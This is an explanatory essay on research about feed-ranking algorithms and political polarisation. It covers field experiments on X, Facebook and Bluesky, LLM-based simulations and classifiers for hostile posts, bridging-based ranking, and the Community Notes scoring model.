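Gauthier and colleagues found that changes in whom people followed probably explain the difference. Following of conservative political activists rose by 0.18 SD among people who switched to the ranked feed. People who switched away from it didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

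To measure the effect of this, the researchers compared the newest-first feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. The newest-first feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed contained about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never left the newest-first setting. There was no such difference before the experiment.

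Switching off a ranked feed can leave people's views unchanged even if the ranking had a large effect on them earlier. Suppose a man joins X, and the ranked feed shows him an angry post about immigration. He likes it and follows its author. When he switches to the newest-first feed two years later, he still sees the author's posts because he follows the account. An experiment that starts on the day he switches will miss any change the ranking had already caused in his views. This could also explain the null results on Facebook, which had ranked its feed for 11 years by 2020.

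Another possibility is that people who had chosen the newest-first feed were more open to persuasion. They were slightly older and better educated than other participants, and more of them used X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the gap between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, but the researchers can't rule out the influence of traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. The data on followed accounts are also limited, covering 2,387 people, of whom only 556 had started on the newest-first feed.

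A better test would randomly assign new users to one feed or the other from their first day, then switch a random half of each group after a year. Users' feed history would then be random too. Only a platform could easily run this test, and the platform would have to keep the ranking stable or at least publish the changes.

### What these experiments can't detect

Even that test would miss part of what ranking does. According to *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), the defining attribute of social media is that users create and distribute content as well as consume it. If Ruth alone gets a newest-first feed, her friends still find posts in their ranked feeds and pass them on to her, and they may repeat the arguments at dinner. Only a change to everyone's feed would alter what reaches her in these ways or what authors have reason to write.

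Short experiments also can't measure the effects of years of use. Participants in Meta's experiments answered surveys after about six weeks on average, while affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. tecunningham guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the experiments measured, because they changed a small part of a person's political information for a short time. Multiplying 0.03 SD by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a substantial part of the rise. However, the multiplier is only a rough guess at how large the effect could be.

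The same blog post gives good reasons to doubt that social media caused most of the rise in polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for about 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. It did not rise consistently in other countries that adopted the same platforms. Americans also hear a lot of partisan talk on cable television and radio. Ranking can still do harm without being the main cause, but this evidence makes the largest estimates hard to believe.

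Experiments in which people leave a platform entirely remove the accounts they follow as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018, in which people who left Facebook became less polarised. tecunningham is sceptical of this result too, because the measure of polarisation included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who leave Facebook will naturally see less of the news it showed them. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer significant, and the two questions about warmth towards the parties showed no significant change.

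### A simulated platform

If an algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow, it matters how those networks would develop without an algorithm. Researchers can't rerun Facebook's history, so Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a small platform with 500 simulated users. Each user had the age, party, religion, income and interests of a real respondent to a US election survey. GPT-4o-mini wrote a fuller biography for each user and then decided what that user would do.

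At each of 10,000 steps, the program picked a user at random. The user could write a post about one of ten news headlines, repost something or follow someone. The user's timeline showed ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers, with a preference for posts that had already been reposted many times.

The users soon sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with an index that is −1 if people follow only their own side and 0 if they follow both sides equally. The average over five runs was −0.84, so about 92 percent of connections were within a party. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80 percent of the followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but partisanship accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in follower counts (a correlation of 0.11).

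The researchers suggest that reposting causes all of these effects. People repost posts that stir their emotions, usually from their own side. Their followers discover the author, and some follow the author too. Each emotional repost therefore affects who will be visible later.

They then tried six remedies, most of them in a stronger form than a real company would accept.

| Remedy | Followers of the most-followed user (203 without a remedy) | Other results |
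|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | 56 | Sorting by party did not fall; partisan users gained a larger advantage |
| Show popular posts less | 132 | No measurable effect on sorting or on partisan users' advantage |
| Show more posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Promote posts that software rates as empathetic or well reasoned | 168 | Sorting fell slightly, to −0.74; partisan users' advantage shrank; attention became slightly more unequal overall |
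| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | More following and reposting, little other change |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems arise even without recommendation algorithms, so changing the ranking will not be enough. Their basic platform doesn't quite show this, because half of each timeline consisted of strangers' posts chosen largely for their reposts, a simple form of engagement-based ranking. The newest-first version is a fairer test. In that version, inequality of followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same number and 1 that one person has them all, so ranking caused much of the inequality. The sorting by party and the advantage of partisan users remained.

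That part of the conclusion fits evidence from real platforms. Mastodon's users favour news from their own side even though Mastodon doesn't rank posts by engagement, and the test accounts on Twitter got one-sided feeds mainly because of the accounts they followed. The conclusion is also compatible with the experiment on X, since people may sort themselves by party on any platform while a ranked feed changes which members of their party they follow.

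The simulation provides less evidence about hostility, because it measured how partisan users were rather than how they treated their opponents. Users also couldn't reply, so it leaves out the arguments that seem to have promoted rage bait on X. Nor could simulated users get bored and leave, so the results don't show whether people would accept any of the remedies.

A deeper problem is that a language model may not behave like the person it plays. Told to act as a Republican engineer who likes fishing, it may produce a caricature who follows only other Republicans. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from two other models, but all three were trained on large collections of human writing and may share the same stereotypes. Some of that writing probably came from social media, where people had already learned what a ranked feed rewards. The simulated users may therefore have habits that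 ranking helped form, even on a platform without ranking.

Field experiments need software, money and willing participants, and platforms increasingly restrict access to their data. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) therefore uses simulated users to compare several remedies before trying them on people.

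## Moving hostile and extreme posts down

Researchers can also test a new ranking on real people without the platform's help, using software that reorders posts before they appear on screen. On X, people whose feeds showed almost no hostile political posts for a week became about two points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer, while people who saw more of these posts became about two points colder. On Bluesky, a feed that demoted toxic posts and very active accounts was calmer and more enjoyable than an engagement-ranked one, but it did not give people a more accurate idea of what others were posting.

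### A survey measure turned into a scoring prompt

Software that moves hostile posts down first has to recognise them. A list of rude words would miss a polite post urging a party to ignore an election it has lost. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started instead from a questionnaire. Political scientists had used it with about 32,000 Americans to measure eight attitudes that they considered harmful to democracy:

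- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in areas that vote for the other party
- support for violence against opponents
- willingness to vote for candidates on one's own side who break democratic rules
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters
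- rejection of facts that favour the other side

The questionnaire measures people's attitudes, so Jia and colleagues rewrote each item as a rule for judging how far a post would encourage that attitude in its readers. For dislike of opponents, a rater looks for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post scores 1 if it has neither, 2 if it has one, and 3 if it has both. A post that calls Republicans vermin who have ruined every school in America would score 3. The eight item scores add up to a total between 8 and 24.

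Two of the researchers scored 405 political Facebook posts by hand. In March 2023 the team randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to read 60 of the posts in one of six feeds on a mock site, or to see no feed. Reading took about seven minutes. Participants then rated the other party on the feeling thermometer.

| Feed | Warmth towards the other party, compared with the engagement-ranked feed (points) |
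|---|---|
| No feed | +8.1 |
| Hostile posts moved down | +5.0 |
| Newest posts first | +4.8 |
| Hostile posts replaced | +4.5 |
| Hostile posts blurred behind a warning | +3.2 (not significant) |
| Equal mix of liberal and conservative posts | +1.0 (not significant) |

People who read nothing felt warmest toward their opponents. Both feeds therefore probably made people colder, but the re-ranked feed did so less than the engagement-ranked one. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, and the effects on warmth came mainly from people with weak party loyalties.

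People who saw posts blurred with warnings were much more likely to feel that the site threatened free speech, a drawback that moving posts down did not have. The warnings also did little to improve Republicans' feelings about Democrats. People who read the re-ranked feed didn't spend significantly less time on it, and Democrats liked it better than the engagement-ranked feed.

No platform could score millions of posts by hand, so the researchers gave GPT-4 the same definitions and scoring rules and asked it for a rating and a reason. Its ranking of 200 new posts correlated at 0.75 with the human ranking. In another experiment, with 558 people, readers were 5.5 points warmer after a feed ordered by GPT-4's scores than after the engagement-ranked feed, and 5.9 points warmer after one ordered by the human scores.

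These effects are large compared with those in field experiments, but the study's conditions made large effects more likely. Participants gave their ratings right after reading, and every post on the mock site was political, whereas politics makes up only a few percent of many people's feeds.

### Reordering X in the browser

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used this method on X during the 2024 election campaign. Several researchers from the laboratory study were on the team, and the journal *Science* published the work in November 2025.

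Participants installed an extension for the Chrome or Edge browser. When they opened the For You feed, X's servers sent the browser a batch of about 35 posts, including five advertisements. The extension intercepted the batch before it was displayed and forwarded it to the researchers' server. There, a small language model identified the political posts in about half a second, and a larger one, GPT-3.5, checked each of them for the eight attitudes. The server then returned the batch in its new order, and the browser displayed it as if it had come straight from X. The process added about three seconds when the feed first opened, including for the control groups.

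The researchers treated a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. They moved it down by its position times the number of attitudes it expressed times ten, so a post in third place that expressed four attitudes would fall 120 places. Anyone who scrolled far enough could still find it, but the median participant looked at only 94 posts a day, so for most people moving a post down was nearly the same as removing it.

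Adding hostile posts was harder because the extension couldn't access all the posts on X. The researchers used posts that X had recommended in the past day to other participants with the same political leaning. They picked at random from the 100 highest-scoring posts and inserted about one for every 30 posts in the feed. If Ruth had taken part, she would have received posts that X had picked for other Democrats, probably including many attacks on Republicans.

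The 1,256 people who completed the study were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5 percent political. They saw their normal feed for three days. For the next seven, the extension reduced hostile posts for about half of one group of 727 people and increased them for about half of another group of 529. The rest of each group served as its control. Before the change, hostile posts made up 10.6 percent of what participants saw.

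| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts reduced | Hostile posts increased |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked the day after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

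All these scales run from 0 to 100, and every difference in feelings is statistically significant. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt. The effects on warmth did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The estimates of warmth after the experiment are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points for reduced exposure and from −4.79 to −0.17 for increased exposure. Together, the two results are stronger evidence than either alone, because separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since about three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

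The two effects were about the same size, which is harder to explain because the reduction removed hostile posts equal to nearly 10 percent of the feed, while the increase added only about 2 percent. The added posts may have had more influence because they were among the most hostile available, or the similarity may be chance. Beckwith, in a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, writes that "even small changes in exposure" can influence feelings. That describes the increase fairly well, but the reduction was a large change that removed nine in ten of the hostile posts people would have seen.

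In the laboratory sample, ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so 2.1 points is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The 2020 experiments on Facebook found no significant change in affective polarisation, but they altered feeds much more broadly. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility, for people who saw a lot of politics, and asked about feelings the next day. They also measured only warmth towards the other party, not the gap in warmth between the two parties.

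### Persistence and the cost to the platform

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of their effects to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The last survey came one day after the experiment, so nobody knows whether participants still felt warmer a month later.

The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in the surveys inside the feed. In the final survey, people reported how often they had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, and there was no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the emotional effects were probably short-lived, although people may also have had trouble remembering how they felt over the week. A platform that adopted the ranking would apply it every day, so the effect might not need to continue after the ranking stops. It could still fade as people got used to calmer feeds,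 which is one reason other researchers later ran alternative feeds for six months.

The researchers found no significant effect on visits, time spent, posts, replies, likes or reposts. This is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems, because most of the measured differences were toward less engagement. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2 percent of the posts they saw, against 5.0 percent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 percent, against 0.74 percent. They also made under 3 percent fewer daily visits. The sample was too small to distinguish such a drop from chance, but if real, it would be about 17 times as large as the 0.15 percent gain in sessions that Meta presented to investors as a success.

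Political posts drew more reactions than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, which is evidence against part of the claim that ranking for engagement favours hostility. In this sample, a ranking that favoured reactions would have promoted political posts in general, including hostile ones. The analysis was exploratory. X's ranking also gives replies far more weight than likes, so it may have promoted hostile posts more than a simple count of reactions suggests.

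### Feeds and beliefs about what is normal

William Brady's experiment on Bluesky tested for a different kind of harm. People learn what is normal from what others do and seem to approve of. According to the theory behind the experiment, an engagement-ranked feed gives them a misleading sample, because a small number of extreme users write much of the hostile material and the ranking spreads it further.

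Suppose Ruth follows 100 people from her town. Five of them each write ten angry posts a day about the other party, and the other 95 each write one mild post. The angry people are 5 percent of those she follows, but they write 50 of the 145 posts, or 34 percent. If the ranking shows each angry post twice as often as a mild one, angry posts rise to 51 percent of what she sees, and she might conclude that half the town is angry.

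This mistake could change her behaviour even if the posts never made her angry. She might decide that insults are acceptable and start using them. Or she might stop posting about politics for fear of attack, which would leave more of the conversation to the angry five. Brady told Kellogg Insight that many people keep their opinions to themselves partly for this reason.

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) tested the theory over eight weeks with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky. Nature's referees approved the plan before the experiment began, and the journal later published the referees' reports. Besides a newest-first feed, the researchers built an engagement feed, which chose from the most popular posts of the past day and week those most like the posts a user had reacted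 to before.

The third feed, called "diversified extremity", started from the same predictions but reordered the political posts using this formula:

**Score = α × P(toxic) + β × P(constructive) + γ × (superposter)**

P(toxic) is the probability that a reader would find the post rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and P(constructive) is the probability that a reader would find it specific or well reasoned. Google's Perspective software estimates both. The last term is 1 if the author has posted more than five times in 24 hours and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights so that toxicity and frequent posting counted against a post and constructiveness counted in its favour.

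Two of the formula's three terms depend on what a post contains, which contradicts Brady's statement to Kellogg Insight that the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". The feed applied all three terms together, so the experiment can't show whether moving down posts from the most active accounts alone would have been enough.

The researchers first planned to reserve at least a quarter of the political posts for the other party. They dropped the quota after a referee questioned it, partly because Bluesky has few conservative posts. On such a platform, the feed mainly replaces extreme posts from the user's own side with moderate ones.

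### What the three feeds changed

Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media* reports that the engagement feed showed roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election and nearly 80 percent more after it. Kellogg Insight gives a lower figure, 57.3 percent, for political posts after the election. The two figures would be consistent if the 80 percent applied only to outrage, but Northwestern IPR gives it for both outrage and political content. The diversified feed showed less outrage and fewer toxic and political posts than the engagement feed.

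In the published peer reviews, one referee objected that this only checked that the software worked, since a feed built to show fewer toxic posts will show fewer of them. The researchers replied that they were also measuring moral and emotional language, which need not be toxic, as in a shamefaced apology.

The diversified feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, even though its formula rewarded them. The researchers found two likely reasons. About a tenth of the constructive posts also expressed outrage, for example by proposing a policy while condemning the people who had blocked it, and the engagement feed favoured these. The most active accounts also wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people, so showing fewer of their posts removed some of both.

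The results for beliefs were mixed. Before the study began, a referee pointed out that people who think those around them accept more toxic posts might be right, so a change in belief would not prove that the belief was false. The researchers therefore compared participants' guesses about how common different kinds of post were with counts from Bluesky. They also compared participants' guesses about what others found acceptable with participants' own views.

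Before the election, people with the engagement feed were worse than those with the newest-first feed at judging how common moral, emotional and group-related posts were. After the election there was no significant difference. The diversified feed did not make people significantly more accurate than the engagement feed in either period, so the redesign failed at one of its main aims. The change may have been too small to affect accuracy. Participants whose feeds had more of this material removed were no more accurate than those whose feeds had less removed, but the amounts removed differed by only about 2.5 percentage points of the feed.

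People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts but underestimated how acceptable others found them, which contradicted the simplest version of the theory. Brady suggests that toxic posts often start fights, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. If so, Ruth might see many insults without concluding that insults are normal.

The engagement feed led people to overestimate hostility between the parties. According to one referee's summary of the results, people with the newest-first feed also felt less animosity themselves. Their own animosity was a secondary outcome. The researchers had replaced it as a main outcome at the planning stage, after referees warned that the sample was too small to detect the effects expected from earlier studies.

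The same referee questioned the statistics because the study tested many outcomes, and more tests produce more false positives on average. The researchers corrected for this in their exploratory analyses but not in their main ones, arguing that they had predicted the direction of each effect in advance. The referee replied that predicting the direction does not remove the problem.

### Enjoyment and use on Bluesky

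People with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. Northwestern University (2026) says more cautiously that the redesign did not hurt users' overall experience. Either result is encouraging for social media companies worried that a diversified feed would bore users.

The evidence on use is much weaker. Weekly logins did not differ significantly between the three feeds, but participants were instructed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so their logins don't measure how often they would have come back by choice.

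The feeds also had no significant effect on whether people reacted to hostile, moral or political posts, but such reactions were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. For most kinds of post, the researchers could rule out only falls of more than about 50 to 70 percent and rises of more than about 100 to 175 percent. The results are therefore consistent with a feed cutting these reactions by a third.

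### Posts that the software misjudges

Re-ranking by content depends on software that can read a post correctly. GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the human one, but its agreement with the human raters varied widely across the eight attitudes. For support for undemocratic practices, Jia and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave the right score to 72.5 percent of 200 test posts. The human raters had found no such support in 99 percent of the posts, so a program that always answered "none" would have been right 99 percent of the time. At least 53 of GPT-4's 55 errors must have been false alarms.

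The scoring rules may have contributed. Under the instructions for this attitude, a post scored 2 out of 3 if it contained name-calling or strong emotion, even if it supported nothing undemocratic. An angry post about potholes could therefore be scored as a threat to democracy.

The field experiment on X used yes-or-no judgments on eight attitudes and flagged posts that expressed at least four, which should have excluded many mild posts. But dislike of opponents, distrust of people, social distance and rejection of inconvenient facts tend to occur together, so a post can reach the threshold without supporting violence or rule-breaking. The posts the experiment called "antidemocratic" were probably mostly ordinary partisan hostility. The software flagged 34 percent of political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29 percent in Democrats', but the experiment can't show how much of this gap comes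 from differences in the posts and how much from the software's errors.

Perspective also mislabels some posts. In Brady and colleagues' pilot, for example, it gave a toxic label to a post full of swearing by someone delighted that a design program had finally become usable. The diversified feed penalised only political posts, so it would have left that one alone, but it could have penalised a similar outburst of joy on election night. The rule about frequent posting can also penalise the wrong people, since a local reporter who posts ten updates on a vote count gets the same penalty as someone who posts ten tirades.

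Such errors don't invalidate the experiments' results, because people were randomly assigned to feeds and their feelings changed however accurate the labels were. The errors matter more to the people whose posts the software demotes. Jia and colleagues warn that a language model may misread the way a particular community speaks, and that users may learn to write posts that trick it.

### Justified anger

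A harder objection, which applies even to a perfect classifier, is that some hostility is deserved. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that anger may be an appropriate response to injustice and that protest is essential to politics. Suppose a prisoner dies after guards ignore his calls for a doctor, and his sister writes that the sheriff belongs in prison and that the party protecting him is a disgrace. Her post is emotional, distrustful and hostile to a party, but it might also be the most important post her neighbours could read that day.

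The experiments can't detect this harm because they treat warmth towards the other party as success. If Ruth reads an accurate report that Republicans in her state plan to close polling stations in Democratic areas, she will probably feel colder towards Republicans, and with reason. A feed that hid the report would keep her warmer, and her higher thermometer rating would count as an improvement.

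Brady and colleagues argue that their filter targets personal attacks and leaves strong moral opinions in place. Their pilot gives some support for this, since high-ranking posts in the diversified feed included one that called a Supreme Court justice an insurrectionist. In the live results, however, the diversified feed showed fewer posts that combined reasoned argument with outrage than the engagement feed did. Some of the difference arose because the engagement feed ranked outrage higher and so promoted these posts, but they are the kind of post that defenders of justified anger want to protect.

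Jia and colleagues suggest balancing several values instead of pursuing one. A ranking could, for example, add points for evidence or public importance and subtract them for hostility. Somebody would still have to decide how many points an angry post from someone's sister should lose. Rewarding posts that people on both sides approve of leaves more of that judgment to readers, though a post that accuses one side may still rank low.

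### Whether newest-first order does as well

If engagement ranking causes the harm, platforms might not need software that judges posts. In the laboratory, newest-first order did about as well as moving hostile posts down, with a difference of 0.2 points. On Bluesky, the newest-first feed matched the actual mix of posts on the platform more closely than the diversified feed did. Piccardi and colleagues did not include a newest-first feed on X, so their experiment can't show whether software that judges posts is necessary.

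The Bluesky comparison depends on what a feed should represent. The researchers measured how accurately people judged what others post by comparing their judgments with the actual share of posts, which a newest-first feed reproduces almost by definition. In the example of Ruth's town, such a feed would be 34 percent angry. That matches the town's posts, but only 5 percent of its people are angry. In their replies to the referees, Brady and colleagues explain that they designed the diversified feed to reflect a platform's users, including those who seldom post. It might have done better if they had measured accuracy against users rather than posts.

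The laboratory result also may not hold on real platforms. The mock site used a fixed set of posts, so nobody could gain a place in the newest-first feed by posting all day. On Facebook in 2020, newest-first order made feeds more civil but did not measurably change affective polarisation.

Facebook users with the newest-first feed also spent less time on the platform, which is the main reason a company would prefer to re-rank. On Bluesky, slightly more people dropped out of the newest-first group than out of the other two, but the difference was not significant. Researchers would have to compare re-ranking with newest-first order on the same platform, among people who are free to close the app, to find out which retains more users.

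## Ranking for approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts valued by people who usually disagree with each other. It depends less on anyone's definition of hostility. An angry post can rank high if people on both sides think the anger is justified.

The best-tested use of the idea is Community Notes, a system on X in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. The notes it selects are mostly accurate and reduce sharing of the posts they correct, but X publishes fewer than one in ten notes, often after the post has received most of its views. The evidence for ranking ordinary posts this way is weaker. In a laboratory experiment, bridging produced more agreement than personalised engagement ranking, but less than a random selection of posts.

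### What counts as bridging

*Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) proposed the method as an alternative to engagement ranking and newest-first order. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) defines the goal as more understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue or cooperate productively. No platform can measure trust post by post, so Ovadya and Thorburn look for signs of it. They consider "diverse approval" the most promising sign, meaning that people who normally disagree with an author, or with each other, like the same post.

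Suppose X shows three posts to 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. A joke about Republicans being stupid gets 30 likes from Democrats and 1 from Republicans. A complaint about a broken pedestrian crossing gets 14 from Democrats and 12 from Republicans, and a Republican's civil case for lower taxes gets 5 and 20. The joke has the most likes overall, and a ranking that predicts what Ruth will like puts it first. A simple bridging rule could score each post by the lower of its two like counts. The crossing post would then come first with 12, the tax post second with 5 and the joke last with 1.

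People can approve of a post without agreeing with it. Ruth might like the tax post because it is fair to people like her, and still oppose the tax cut. Bridging is also different from adding posts from the other side. Ovadya and Thorburn doubt that exposure to opponents is a good sign of bridging, because some research suggests that showing people opponents' posts indiscriminately can make relations worse.

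### Estimating approval from reactions or from text

A platform can estimate diverse approval by checking whether a post's likes come from people who usually disagree with each other. It can infer who disagrees with whom from past likes or from the accounts people follow. This method doesn't require analyzing the post's content, so it works for videos and in languages that classifiers handle badly. But a new post has no reactions, and on a platform as one-sided as Bluesky, few people on the other side may ever see it.

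The other way is to score the text. Google's Perspective software, which Brady and colleagues used to find toxic posts, also has experimental classifiers for qualities that might help a post bridge a divide, such as compassion, curiosity, reasoning and personal story. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes a feed that ranked posts and comments by this formula:

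**Score = average of bridging qualities − average of negative qualities**

The negative qualities include insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. If a post's bridging qualities average 0.5 and its negative qualities average 0.15, it scores 0.35. In a field experiment, a feed ranked by this score slightly reduced affective polarisation.

A text score is available as soon as someone posts, but it measures how the post reads rather than whether opponents approved of it. A patient, well-reasoned case for banning abortion might score high and still anger most of the people it was meant to persuade.

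Researchers at Indiana University combined the two approaches in a ranking for ordinary posts. According to CNetS, their research group, it scores the emotional response a post evokes and the range of political views among the people who engage with it. Indiana University's *CHAI Prosocial ranking algorithm submission (test)* explains that the researchers trained models on the tone of past replies to predict whether a post would draw harmful ones, and the ranking depends partly on that prediction.

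### The formula behind Community Notes

On Community Notes, contributors propose short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. X infers contributors' points of view from how they have rated other notes, rather than asking for their politics.

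Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method when the system still had that name. All of them worked at Twitter. Their model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

**Predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is how generous this rater is compared with others.
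- The note intercept is how helpful people find this note after the model has allowed for everything else. X uses it as the note's score.
- The rater factor and note factor are positions on a scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, the prediction rises, and if they have opposite signs, it falls.

The software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings. Raters who keep agreeing end up on the same side of the scale. The scale tends to resemble the political left-right spectrum because politics explains much of the disagreement about notes, but the formula doesn't require this.

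The fitting also includes regularisation, a penalty on large values that stops the model from reading too much into a few ratings:

**Minimise: Σ (rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)**

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so when either viewpoint or helpfulness could explain a note's support, the model tends to attribute it to viewpoint. A note gets a high intercept only if raters with different factors rate it helpful.

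In 2022 a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 for publication, and one at or below −0.08 was labeled "not helpful". *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same thresholds. Under the current rule, as described in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the note factor must also be between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass other checks, including minimums on how far its helpful ratings exceed its unhelpful ones. X then briefly delays showing the note. The note can still lose its status until X locks the result two weeks after the note was written.

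### Two notes with equal support

Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater intercept is 0, and there is no regularisation. Democrats have a rater factor of +1 and Republicans −1. One note corrects a claim about crime and another a claim about school spending. Three of four raters call each note helpful.

| | Crime note | Schools note |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats' ratings | 3 helpful | 2 helpful |
| Republicans' ratings | 1 not helpful | 1 helpful, 1 not helpful |
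| Share of helpful ratings | 75% | 75% |
| Note factor | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Note intercept** | **0.3** | **0.55** |

For the crime note, the model has to predict 1 for Democrats and 0 for the Republican. If *i* is the note intercept and *f* the note factor:

**0.2 + i + f = 1**

**0.2 + i − f = 0**

Adding the two equations gives 0.4 + 2i = 1, so *i* is 0.3. For the schools note, the best single prediction for two Republicans who disagree is 0.5, so the right-hand side of the second equation becomes 0.5. The sum is then 0.4 + 2i = 1.5 and *i* is 0.55, so only the schools note passes 0.40.

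In this simplified model, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus μ. A hundred more helpful ratings from Democrats would leave the crime note at 0.3, because their approval rate is already 100 percent. One helpful rating from a second Republican would raise it to 0.55. Unlike in a majority vote, a small group therefore counts as much as a large one.

Without regularisation, one helpful rating from each side would be enough to publish a note. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on intercepts works as if every note began with about nine imaginary ratings that pull its score towards zero. With only four ratings, the schools note would score about 0.17. If equal numbers of people on each side rate a note and everyone on one side finds it helpful, Laprevotte's formula gives roughly these requirements:

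| Share of the other side that finds the note helpful | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 30% | 72 |
| 20% or less | No number is enough |

A note that everyone likes can appear quickly, while a contested one needs several times as many ratings. A contested note also needs substantial support, though not a majority, from the side that likes it less.

### How well Community Notes works

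Twitter first used a simpler rule, publishing notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful. Wojcik and colleagues compared the two rules in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw a note chosen by the old rule were 22 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and people who saw a note chosen by the new model were 41 percent less likely. Democrats rated the new model's notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points.

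The 41 percent is probably too high, because the researchers used that survey to pick the best of several algorithms, and the top result in such a comparison is usually inflated a little by chance. In a survey of 15,935 people the following April, the effect was 26 percent and didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Notes had no clear effect on how accurate people said the tweets were. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a tweet's facts are wrong but still feel it expresses a larger truth. In a separate test during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

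Laprevotte summarises later research in which notes had larger effects, reducing reshares of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent. Medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and professional fact-checkers and note writers agree far more often than they disagree.

The main weakness is that few notes are published, and those few appear late. X publishes about 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By the time a note appears, a post has typically had about 80 percent of its engagement. If the note then halves the remaining resharing, total resharing falls by only about 10 percent. Meta, which adopted X's method for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, reports that it publishes 6 percent of notes. It concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

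Many notes stay unpublished because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every test except the 0.40 threshold. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Most would never get more, since 69 percent of the older ones received no ratings that counted after three days.

X has responded to the criticism. It began testing a new scoring method in November 2025, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. According to Laprevotte, a second model now publishes some notes with fewer ratings after the main model has considered them. Laprevotte proposes going further by publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not, and outside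 raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X published. For notes that both published, the rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster, a small part of a 26-hour delay.

### From notes to ordinary posts

Ranking notes is easier than ranking a feed. Raters answer a direct question about whether a note is helpful, whereas a like can mean agreement, sympathy or friendship with the author. X also gives each note the same score for all users. It can leave most notes unpublished, but a feed has to fill every slot, even if nothing available appeals to both sides.

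Facebook tried diverse approval on comments, which are closer to ordinary posts. Ovadya writes that Facebook apparently ranked comments higher when they drew positive reactions from a diverse audience. Ovadya and Thorburn's source for the experiments is the internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, which mention "diverse positive motifs" as a way to find good conversations. The method suits comments because comments under one post usually share a subject and an audience, so a joke about cats has less of an advantage over a comment on taxes.

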